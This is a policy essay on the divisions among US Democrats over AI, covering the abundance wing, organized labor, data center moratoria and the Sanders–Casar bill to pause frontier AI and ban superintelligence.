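# How Democrats divide over AI, and how far any of them back a pause

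## The Democratic coalition and the meaning of an AI pause

Democrats in the United States disagree about artificial intelligence. Some want the country to build it faster, with union crews and new power plants. Others want to tax the companies behind it, break them up, or make them prove that their products are safe. A few want to pause the most advanced work. In this debate, a *pause* means a legal halt to developing more capable frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) until developers and regulators meet stated conditions. Existing models would stay in use.

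An AI pause now has prominent supporters in the Democratic coalition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on September 3, 2026, announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Sanders, of Vermont, is formally an independent, but he caucuses with Senate Democrats and has twice run for the party's presidential nomination. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, his partner on the bill, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House Democrats.

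Few Democrats have followed them. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill had, and by early December no wing of the party had adopted a pause as a demand.

### The wings

A wing is a group within the party that shares aims, allies and donors. It may have a formal organization or none.

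The *abundance wing* holds that Democrats should make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. That outlook favors building data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models. Governors who also want to build more have courted the AI industry. Axios reported in December 2025, in *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, that Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had promised to defeat China "in the battle for AI supremacy" and that Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan had advertised 2,500 union construction jobs from one OpenAI project.

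*Organized labor*, which gives the party money, volunteers and votes, is split over AI. The building trades expect work from it because their members build data centers and power plants. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, see it as a threat and want a human operator in every self-driving truck.

The *anti-monopoly wing* sees concentrated corporate power as the main problem and antitrust law as a main remedy. Its members ask who owns the models and who profits from them, much as they would with railroads or online search.

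*Safety-focused legislators* are concerned first with what the models themselves might do, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. They usually favor disclosure, testing and licensing rules. States have moved ahead of Congress on these rules, and California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

*Party leaders and presidential hopefuls* need support from all of these groups at once. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has a commission drafting their AI plan, and the leadership's plans so far would regulate AI without halting it. The hopefuls have been even warier of Sanders's proposed pause, as the title of Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) suggests.

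Politicians can belong to more than one wing. Casar is a former labor organizer, a critic of monopolies and a sponsor of the pause. Five weeks after unveiling the pause bill, he led a resolution against any bailout of technology companies if an AI investment bubble bursts. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), eleven members joined him and his co-leader, Maxine Waters of California, including Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who also helps lead the House Democratic AI commission. A politician's wing is therefore a poor guide to whether they will support a pause.

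### Parties as coalitions of groups

One theory of parties helps explain the gap between having a few sponsors and having the support of a whole wing of the party. In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue that the key actors in American parties are interest groups and activists, whom they call *policy demanders*. Each wants something specific from government that it cannot win alone, so they agree on a common agenda and screen candidates for loyalty to it. The groups do most of this screening at the nomination stage, because electing an ally is easier than converting an incumbent.

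In the 2011 working version of the paper, Bawn and colleagues explain the bargaining with an invented country. Shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want schools, the clergy want to ban alcohol and coffee growers want a four-lane highway. The four groups unite behind one candidate. But the highway would raise everyone's taxes, which would alert voters who normally ignore politics, so the partners offer the coffee growers two lanes. The other demands shrink too, and the final program contains only items that some group insisted on.

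The paper also has a small piece of algebra for choosing between a moderate candidate and a more radical one. Let $U_E$ be the value to the party if the moderate wins and $U_C$ the value if the radical wins, with $p_E$ and $p_C$ as their chances of winning. A party that acts as one will prefer the moderate when

$$\frac{U_C}{U_E} < \frac{p_E}{p_C}$$

Groups value the same candidate differently, so they can reach different decisions about whom to back. Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate who supports a pause has a 45% chance of winning and an otherwise identical rival has a 50% chance. Since 50/45 is about 1.11, a group should choose the pause candidate only if it values that candidate's victory at least 11% more than the rival's. An organization founded to prevent superintelligence easily meets that threshold. An antitrust group that likes the idea but cares far more about breaking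 up Google probably does not. A construction union that expects a pause to reduce its members' work values the pause candidate's victory less than the rival's, so it would refuse even if the two were equally electable.

Bawn and colleagues do not discuss a demand that every partner ranks third or fourth, but their theory implies that no group will spend its bargaining power on it, that a single partner with a strong objection can keep it off the agenda, and that it will survive as the personal cause of individual politicians. Private sympathy among leaders does little to change this. In 1947 Joe Martin, the Republican Speaker of the House, had some personal sympathy for a commission against discrimination in hiring, but he explained that his party would not pass one because the industrialists who funded the party would stop their contributions.

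Coalitions do change their positions, though, and the same paper describes two ways this happens. Labor unions and religious groups joined the Democrats in the 1930s for reasons that had little or nothing to do with race. By the 1940s they were among the loudest supporters of civil rights, and in 1948 they helped push a strong civil rights plank at the national convention, which led southern segregationists to walk out. On abortion, new activists entered presidential nomination contests and offered their help to candidates who took their side. A pause could in principle gain support in either way, if existing groups adopted it or if newcomers who cared about little else joined the coalition. The first process took decades for civil rights.

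McCarty and Schickler (2018) contrast the theory that groups are in charge with an older line of work, by Anthony Downs and John Aldrich, that gives primacy to office holders. Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* gives a mild version of the older view, in which ambitious politicians make the decisions but must attend to the groups' interests. The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't quite fit the group theory, since two office holders acted before any large party group had asked them to. Sanders needs the groups' approval less than most politicians do because he has long raised his money from small donors. The theory better explains why his colleagues have been slow to join him.

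### From disclosure to a ban

Proposals to control frontier AI range from weak to strong, and people who say they want to "regulate AI" or "slow it down" could mean almost any of them.

| Measure | What the law demands | May a company develop a more capable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company reports its safety plans, test results or accidents | Yes |
| Outside testing | Independent experts examine the model for dangerous abilities | Yes, unless the law attaches consequences to the results |
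| Licensing | A regulator approves a model before training or release | Yes, with approval at whichever stage the law covers |
| Pause | All developers stop until stated conditions hold | Not until then |
| Permanent ban | Nobody ever builds a specified kind of system | Never, for that kind of system |

Licensing is similar to a pause, and a regulator who approved nothing would in effect impose one. But licensing lets a company go ahead as soon as it satisfies the regulator, while a pause makes even careful companies wait.

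The Sanders–Casar bill combines several of these measures. As ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would pause the most advanced AI work until a new federal department writes safety rules, require federal approval for deployment after that, and permanently ban superintelligence. Most headlines mentioned only the ban. Someone could consistently want the ban without the pause, or the approval system without either, so praise for "the Sanders bill" does not necessarily mean support for all three.

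Two men who responded to the bill on the day of its release took the danger seriously but stopped short of endorsing a pause. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna of California, a vice chair of Casar's own caucus, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

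A *data center moratorium*, a temporary ban on building large computing facilities, falls outside this range because it leaves training legal. The sponsors of the national version have blurred this distinction. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York presented their bill on March 25, 2026, the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill's supporting material, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the bill's prohibition applies to building new AI data centers.

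A company with finished data centers could therefore keep training new models in them. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, find methods that need less computing, or build abroad. The moratorium would begin to constrain the company only as it outgrew its existing capacity. That would still slow AI development, so Sanders had grounds for telling reporters, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026), that his bill was meant to slow the technology's advance. But the effect would be gradual and indirect, and weaker if only one state acted. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has ordered a one-year moratorium in her state, but it doesn't restrict training in Texas.

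Unlike a moratorium on data center construction, a pause would stop the development of stronger models at once and let construction continue, since existing models also need computing to serve their users. Investors might well build less, though, if no better models were coming. The two measures also attract different people. Axios's *AI scrambles the political map* quotes a campaigner from New York's Finger Lakes region who wants to protect small rural towns from "an extractive industry". Someone can hold that view without having an opinion about superintelligence, so counting moratorium supporters would badly overstate support for a pause.

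### What counts as an endorsement

Support for a measure also varies in strength. The weakest form is a member's statement, which takes little effort and is easy to retract or leave vague. Positions can change within months, so any list of them needs dates. In December 2025, Ocasio-Cortez's spokesperson declined to say whether she supported a data center moratorium, and three months later she was sponsoring one.

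Cosponsorship comes next. Members of Congress who cosponsor a bill commit themselves, but nobody else, to a specific text. A cosponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, backs a new cabinet department and prison terms of up to 20 years as well as the pause.

The third grade is a formal vote by a caucus or a union convention, the lowest grade at which a wing can be said to act as a body. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which Casar chairs, held such a vote in November 2025, when it surveyed its members and a super-majority opposed adding language to the annual defense bill that would block state AI laws. Federal override of state law is known as *preemption*. The caucus then announced its opposition as an official position. Casar's signature on a bill does not by itself make the bill a caucus position. Representative Ted Lieu of California drew the same distinction in June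 2026, after the House Democratic AI commission he helps lead rejected a bipartisan draft. He said in Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) that the commission's statement "only speaks for itself", and not for the leadership or the wider caucus.

The highest level is a plank in the party platform, the statement of aims that the national convention adopts every four years. A platform does not bind a candidate, but it records what the groups have agreed on. *Competing for the platform*, a study in the journal *Party Politics*, proposes that a group's position is more likely to appear there when the group is close to the party's ideological middle, loyal and well resourced. Advocates of a pause are newcomers compared with the unions. They also have to wait until 2028 for the next Democratic platform, because parties do not write new ones for midterm elections,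 as Axios noted in *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* in August 2026.

By this measure, a pause on frontier AI has reached the second grade. The Congressional Progressive Caucus is the most likely body to take it to the third, but has not done so. As of mid-November 2026, its *CPC Endorsed Bills* listed twelve endorsements for the year, eleven of them dated July 31. The bills cover subjects such as immigration detention, child poverty and rent fixing, and none concerns frontier models or data centers. This is weak evidence about the caucus's position on the pause, because the July endorsements came almost eight weeks before Sanders and Casar released their text, and the caucus had endorsed no bills since July. It is stronger evidence about the national data center moratorium, which was already four months old in July and was not endorsed.

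Until the end of 2026, none of this could become law without Republicans, who held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. President Trump keeps his veto, and before the election Bloomberg Tax judged in *Scenario Planning Lookahead for the 120th Congress* (2026) that a Democratic Congress would almost certainly be unable to override it. Bills also expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs, and every cosponsor will have to sign on again.

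## The abundance wing: build AI and the power it needs

On December 1, 2026, some House Democrats joined Republicans to pass a major bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), by 249 votes to 176, as Boudreaux reported in *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The bill aims to speed up building by shortening the approval process for large energy projects, and data centers need a great deal of energy.

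Faster approval, or *permitting reform*, is a favorite cause of the abundance wing. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022. Three years later he and Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, published the bestseller *Abundance*. They argue that the United States struggles to build because it has given too many people the power to block projects. *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile essay published in The New Republic in early 2026, points out that the book opens with a scene of future plenty made possible by widely distributed wealth from AI. In that scene, AI pays for social goals only because the gains are shared.

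### The case for building

Representative Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania said "I reject the idea that business is bad" in CNBC's *These Democrats aren't ready to jettison big business* (2026). She had helped write an economic plan for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats. The plan combines lighter permitting for energy projects and fewer rules on homebuilding with universal pre-kindergarten and paid family leave. It leaves out the sweeping taxes on the wealthy that Sanders wants, so much of the money would have to come from economic growth. Democrats who rely on growth in this way have reason to be wary of halting AI, the fastest-growing industry in the country.

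The wing also thinks a lack of computing power is holding AI back. In April, Thompson (2026) wrote in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* that the industry seemed to be moving from a shortage of customers to a shortage of computing power. More computing power requires more data centers, and supplying them with electricity requires power plants and transmission lines, which need permits. Abundance writers have focused on problems with permitting for years.

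The most appealing part of the case is medical. In a May 2026 column, *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms*, Klein complained that the policy debate had "focused on preventing harms to the public". New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog post with an AI-written summary of the column, lists Klein's examples of what AI can do: predicting how proteins fold, detecting pancreatic cancer, finding a new drug for pulmonary fibrosis and forecasting the weather. Klein argued that such successes need public investment. The protein work, for example, depended on the Protein Data Bank, which the public has funded since the 1970s.

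These are good reasons to want AI, but weaker reasons to oppose a pause. The protein and weather systems each do one kind of job, and a halt to more capable general-purpose models would not affect them unless Congress defined the covered systems very broadly. The case against a pause is stronger if the next general-purpose models will do much of the medical research.

The wing's better argument on clean energy is that data centers give the country a reason to build transmission lines that wind and solar farms also need, and rich customers to pay for them. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose money helped create an early pro-abundance foundation, goes much further. According to an essay in The New Republic, he thinks people will never control climate change and should put nearly unlimited resources into an AI that can. So far the buildout has relied heavily on fossil fuel.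 The same essay reports that natural gas supplies more than three-fourths of the on-site power that data centers are now bringing online.

### Writers, New Democrats and governors

People use "abundance" for at least three groups of Democrats and their allies, who want different things from AI law.

The writers and think tanks form a loose movement that includes Republicans. In *Abundance of what?*, Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, counted 15 organizations on the host committee of the movement's latest annual conference and pointed to a new bipartisan Build America Caucus in Congress. The movement has no agreed position on AI. Inclusive Abundance, its main organizing group, lists AI among five core policy areas, and the 2025 conference gave AI about as much time as housing. But Marshall Kosloff, who hosted that conference, recalled saying "We want nothing to do with that"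 when asked about the movement's position on AI.

Klein favors rules, but his emphasis has shifted over time. The Sun Valley Writers' Conference's *Ezra Klein with Willy Walker on AI* quotes his earlier warning that change might soon accelerate to a rate "far faster than is safe for society". In a December 2025 interview on the podcast The Last Invention, he put nearer problems first. According to a summary in StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), he wanted gradual measures to protect children, manage job losses and preserve human autonomy, and he warned against both reckless acceleration and paralyzing regulation. His May 2026 column proposed a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed government purchases of useful AI tools, help for citizens dealing with the bureaucracy, and new public datasets. None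 of these would slow frontier development. The public model would add another developer, although a pause might still allow it if it only matched existing private models.

The New Democrat Coalition, which had 115 House members in February 2026, published an AI platform in July 2025, a day after President Trump released his own plan. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) described the platform as an alternative on regulation and competition that kept the Republicans' emphasis on innovation. The coalition's *Innovation Agenda* (2025) defends tax breaks for private research and the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. Members want the government to have the expertise to judge AI, and they want companies to keep developing it. The coalition also overlaps with the left. Sarah McBride of Delaware is a member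 of both the coalition and Casar's Congressional Progressive Caucus.

Governors such as Shapiro and Whitmer wanted the investment. Whitmer called the OpenAI project in Michigan the largest in the state's history, but the site's permanent jobs number just over 450, less than a fifth of the construction jobs. A governor who courts a data center commits to very little on AI rules. When Axios asked whether Shapiro backed the Teamsters' demand on self-driving trucks, his spokesperson declined to say. Not all centrist governors court the industry. Abigail Spanberger of Virginia and Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, both former New Democrats, won in 2025 after attacking data centers, and Hochul has since turned to a moratorium.

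Technology investors have also adopted the word "abundance". Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, describes a "Tech Right" that believes AI means abundance, that regulation helps China and that one federal law should override the states. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool" for AI companies that want more energy. That warning is fair, and The New Republic traces much of the movement's funding to Silicon Valley, but neither point shows what Klein or the New Democrats would do about a dangerous model.

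### Permits, power lines and the bill for the grid

The wing's policies are most concrete on energy. The developer of an interstate transmission line may need approval from several federal agencies. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, those agencies must study the environmental effects before they decide, and opponents can challenge the decision in court. Each step can add months or years.

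BAAJA would set new deadlines for federal project reviews, according to Patel (2026), in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*. It would also change the rules for transmission, which matters to the climate because a wind farm is of little use if its power can't reach a city. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, found that even environmental groups fighting the bill considered its transmission reforms vital to the country's climate goals.

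When a utility upgrades its grid to serve a data center, it can spread the cost across all its customers' bills, so households may help pay for the data center's connection. BAAJA would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades needed to serve them. States could use the revenue to lower rates for existing customers, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) gives an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of the bill's two Democratic sponsors, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The figure comes from a sponsor, citing a power consultancy, so it may be high.

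Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a centrist whose state has more data centers than any other, accepts the same principle. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from his office, opposes subsidies for projects that "externalize their costs onto communities and taxpayers" and includes a bill on data center taxes and disclosure. The New Democrats' plan of February 2026 calls for a national data center strategy that would spread the benefits and costs so that particular places are not overburdened. These proposals put a price on building data centers but set no limit, so a company that expects to earn far more than the grid charge will pay it and build.

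The bill divided Democrats. Fifteen of them, about a third of the party's senators, voted for it when it passed the Senate 62–33 on November 19, including Chuck Schumer, the minority leader. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* that opponents objected to the changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while supporters thought no better deal was possible with a Republican president. Tribes condemned the bill for removing requirements to consult them, as Huntington (2026) reported in *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate*.

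The left attacked the bill fiercely. *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors* (Regunberg, 2026) argued that it would "eviscerate" the Clean Water Act and other laws, and that its passage exposed abundance as a right-wing enterprise. As evidence, it quoted a delighted Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. Miller's approval shows that the White House wanted the bill, but it doesn't make the transmission reforms less useful. A more practical worry is that Trump's officials will apply the new rules unevenly. Representative Josh Harder of California, speaking to DiGangi for *Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* (2026), warned that the administration would face "a very high price" for continuing its "political vendetta" against solar and wind.

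### Retraining and a single federal standard

On jobs, the wing would rather help workers adapt than slow the technology down. The New Democrats said their 2025 platform centered on middle-class workers. One of its proposals would give universities a deduction from their endowment tax for expanding science and engineering education. The White House also favors training workers. *In Summary*, the National Governors Association's guide to the administration's March 2026 legislative framework, describes federal support for AI training through existing schools, apprenticeships and workforce programs. Retraining is easy to agree on because it doesn't restrict companies, but that also means it doesn't address what a frontier model might do.

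A single federal standard is more contentious. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democratic AI commission, put his argument to the White House and the industry as a choice between regulation "coming from 17 states" and regulation from Congress (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, January 2026). In April, he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package covering AI standards, evaluation and research funding (PYMNTS, 2026).

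Companies like the idea of one federal standard because they would have one set of rules to follow, but a Democrat who supports one still has almost everything about it left to decide, including how strict it should be. The White House wants Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and not to create a new AI rulemaking body. Sanders and Casar also want national rules, but with a halt.

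### The writers who fear the technology

In September 2026, three writers close to the abundance movement published essays that took the danger of losing control of AI very seriously. All three worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, while people grow less able to follow.

Kelsey Piper writes for *The Argument*, a magazine that supports abundance. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of their research to AI. OpenAI has announced "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and there are not enough people to supervise all the AI researchers the companies hope to run. Piper wants the government to regulate these companies, and thinks the public would try to stop them if it knew their plans.

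The day Piper's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trains new models, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Matthew Yglesias, a columnist who has long argued for building more housing, admitted in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026) that he first thought little of the news because he already knew how many AI employees shared Coxon's fears. He then explained what he considered the right order of steps for preventing "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement".

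Thompson was writing about the same fears when Coxon resigned. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), he noted that more than 1,000 people, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a July letter warning that AI might accelerate beyond human control. Most of the signers then went back to work on more powerful models. Thompson wrote that, judging by their words, they were "begging the world to force them to hit the brakes".

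So at least two of the wing's writers, Piper and Yglesias, want government or industry to restrain AI self-improvement, the fastest form of AI progress. That would slow frontier development, quite possibly by a lot, because the companies plan to automate much of their research. A rule aimed only at self-improvement would still be narrower than the Sanders–Casar pause, since a company could keep training stronger models as long as people ran the research. It would also reduce the benefits the wing is counting on, since an AI that can do medical research with little supervision could probably do AI research too.

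In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) also weakened one of the wing's own objections to slowing down by pointing out that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. If a pause reduced data center construction, some of the electricians and capital could move to apartments and power lines. The adjustment would hurt investors and some towns, but an abundance Democrat should welcome the new use.

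### From "build more" to "do not pause"

The abundance argument about housing depends on who gains and who loses. If an apartment building is worth $10 million to its future tenants and costs the neighbors $1 million in noise and lost light, the city as a whole is better off with it. But the neighbors get none of the gain, so if they hold a veto they will use it, and the city ends up with too few homes.

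Frontier AI could reverse the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $10 billion to its developer and users but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the benefit. The developer would bear only a small part of that damage, so it has good reason to go ahead, and the world ends up with too much risk. Sanders (2026) makes this point in *Pause AI Development NOW*, where he writes that an AI that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem", not an American or a Chinese one.

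Data centers' noise, water use and pollution are local, as with housing, but they can seriously harm the neighbors. The New Republic reports that Elon Musk's company xAI began running a data center in Memphis without going through the permitting process, and that it worsened a community's already bad air. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. The procedures that abundance writers complain about might have protected people in this case. An abundance Democrat could reasonably want fewer hearings for apartments and stricter ones for gas turbines.

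The case against local vetoes therefore doesn't apply to frontier AI. If anything, the wing's own grid policy supports regulating it. BAAJA makes a data center pay for the upgrades it causes, on the principle that builders should bear the costs they impose on others. No company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe after the fact, so applying that principle to AI requires measures taken in advance, such as compulsory insurance, testing, licensing or a pause. The right measure depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

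Thompson thinks that most disputes about AI policy depend on whether AI is a "normal" technology (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have argued that it is, in the way that electricity and cars were. They expect AI to cause bubbles, job losses and a spell of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as it did with coal mining and meatpacking. Klein had Narayanan on his podcast in October 2026 to hear that case (The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026).

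This view gives the wing its best argument against a pause. If AI is normal, its harms will arrive piecemeal and lawmakers can correct them as they go, while a pause would delay cures for people who are sick now. Nobody counts those losses, just as nobody counts the families who would have lived in a building that the neighbors blocked. In May, Thompson offered some evidence for normality: ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising pay for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. These figures are evidence about how fast AI is changing the economy, but much weaker evidence about whether companies can control the systems in their own laboratories, which was the worry behind the September essays. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) compared people predicting the behavior of a superintelligence to ants, five million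 years ago, wondering what humans might do to their anthills. If the comparison is right, neither side has much basis for confidence.

Abundance writers have another objection, based on their experience with permits. Reviews that began as sensible safeguards tend to grow until they block nearly everything, and a pause that lasts until a new department is satisfied could do the same. Supporters of a pause could adopt the wing's own remedy and give the department a deadline, but they would then have to choose what happens if the rules aren't ready by then. Letting the project go ahead is usually a tolerable default for a power line, but for someone who shares Piper's fears, letting AI development resume without the rules would defeat the purpose of the pause.

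## Organized labor: jobs, bargaining and construction work

On December 1, 2026, the day the House passed the permitting bill, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), called for an immediate pause on dangerous frontier AI. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), she wanted companies to stop developing and deploying systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until enforceable, independently verified safeguards are in place. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

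That is an unusual position for an American union leader. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported six days later, in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, that many unions see reasons to back the AI industry. Even the unions that fear AI mostly fight about its use at work. They want a say in how employers use it and a share of the money it makes.

### Bargaining over AI at work

Employers can usually install new software without a union's consent, because many union contracts contain a *management-rights clause* that leaves these decisions to the company. The employer can then choose its own AI tools but must still tell the union and discuss how they will affect workers, as the employment lawyer Adam Forman explained in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. The union may win severance pay for the people a tool replaces, but it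 can't keep the tool out.

Unions therefore try to write stronger terms into their contracts. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas has won six months' notice of new technology, retraining and severance pay, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI*. In 2023 it added a clause covering technology the hotels already use. For example, if a hotel adds AI to its check-in kiosks after settling the terms for them, the union can bargain again over notice, training and severance.

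Other demands concern software that schedules, scores or disciplines workers. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, published AI principles in October 2025. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reported that the principles call for human review of automated decisions and a ban on AI surveillance that penalizes workers or helps break unions. AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution from July 2026, goes further. It opposes any AI system that affects hiring, discipline or firing unless the union has negotiated protections first, and it commits the union to defending workers who refuse to adopt unsafe or untested systems.

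Human staffing rules are stricter still, because they apply however cheap or capable the machine becomes. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a virtual nurse from Nvidia and Hippocratic AI costs $9 an hour to run, while a registered nurse earns roughly $40. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, wants a federal law on safe staffing ratios, which would require hospitals to employ a minimum number of nurses per patient despite that difference. The Teamsters want the same kind of rule for trucks.

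Democratic governors have not always sided with unions. Tech Policy Press reported that Gavin Newsom of California twice vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill to keep a human driver in every self-driving truck, and that Jared Polis vetoed a similar bill in Colorado. Some labor leaders were also unimpressed by Newsom's 2026 executive order on AI. Chrissy Lynch, who heads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, called it "not helpful" in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. She thought its message was right but that it offered only more research, when unions wanted action.

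### What the AFL-CIO resolved in Minneapolis

The AFL-CIO's 65 unions, which represent more than 15 million workers, met in Minneapolis in June 2026 for their first convention since 2022. Delegates easily passed a long economic resolution with a section on AI. AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) contains eight principles, from stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection to "worker voice" in AI research. The campaign to promote them calls for every state to pass laws against harmful uses of AI, for government and employers to strengthen the safety net for people who lose work, and for workers to share in the gains.

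Nothing in the program would stop a laboratory from training a stronger model, though some of the resolution's wording could support a halt. It says that working people should decide "how and whether" AI is developed and deployed. It also demands that employers bargain over development as well as deployment, but this demand covers technology "in the workplace". The section on AI ends by asking politicians to support "responsible and careful technological change". North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists several other resolutions that mention AI, on subjects such as hospital care and veterans' claims, and none calls for a halt to development. The summary says the convention set the movement's agenda for the next five years.

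On energy, the federation is close to the abundance wing. Resolution 7 calls for faster permitting and a bigger grid, and it opposes "false solutions that throttle much-needed investment in the power sector". The federation wants union members to build and run data centers, and it wants the owners to pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. It also wants states to be able to take back a data center's tax break if the owner breaks its promises on labor standards.

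Delegates debated data centers on the convention floor. Afterward the federation's president, Liz Shuler, told Semafor reporter Mueller that they had agreed on a unified approach in which the country could have both the construction jobs and the support of nearby communities. When Mueller suggested that she would not support a data center moratorium, Shuler answered "No." Two months earlier, she had appeared beside Sanders while he was gathering labor support for such a moratorium. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that at that event she called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous".

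Shuler expects to make more progress in state legislatures than in Washington, which is one reason unions oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. When a bipartisan draft bill proposed it in June, the teachers' and flight attendants' unions replied "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

### The building trades' stake in data centers

The AFL-CIO is a coalition, and some of its members earn their living from the AI boom. An apprentice quoted in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) says data centers now make up 60 percent of the work of one local of the electricians' union, the IBEW, in Columbus, Ohio. The work can be grueling. The same article describes 58-hour weeks at an Amazon site near Silicon Valley, where a union steward was eager to leave the job. But the work is plentiful, and Hsu and Martin's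 *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (NPR, 2026) reported that the building trades were already benefiting by Labor Day.

The OpenAI project that Whitmer promoted in Michigan shows what the trades stand to gain. According to Axios, it comes with 2,500 construction jobs and roughly 450 permanent ones, and she expected 1,500 more in the community. If construction takes three years and the data center then runs for twenty, the permanent jobs would provide more work in total than the construction jobs, 9,000 years compared with 7,500.

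An electrician sees it differently, because most of the electrical work ends after three years. Keeping 2,500 construction workers busy for twenty years would take about seven projects of that size in a row. The trades therefore need the boom to continue, and it will last only while investors expect to sell much more AI. A pause could make investors doubt that they need the third or fourth data center.

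Other unions have little to gain from building data centers. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, wrote that unions like the construction work but fear that AI will replace their members elsewhere. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides.

AI companies have reason to stay on good terms with the building trades unions. In August, as public opinion of data centers worsened, Meta announced a training program with the unions' federation, according to Hutchinson's *Meta partners with North America’s Building Trades Unions* (2026). Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reported that some of these unions have also joined businesses to promote what they call "common-sense" regulation of data centers.

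The theory of parties as coalitions would predict the federation's position. Under a moratorium, the electricians in Columbus would lose their next job, while the benefit to a nurse or a screenwriter is uncertain and years away. The members with the most to lose object, and the federation settles on seeking better terms for building. Brent Booker, the president of the Laborers' union, which represents construction workers, told Axios that "data centers are coming" and that union labor should build them.

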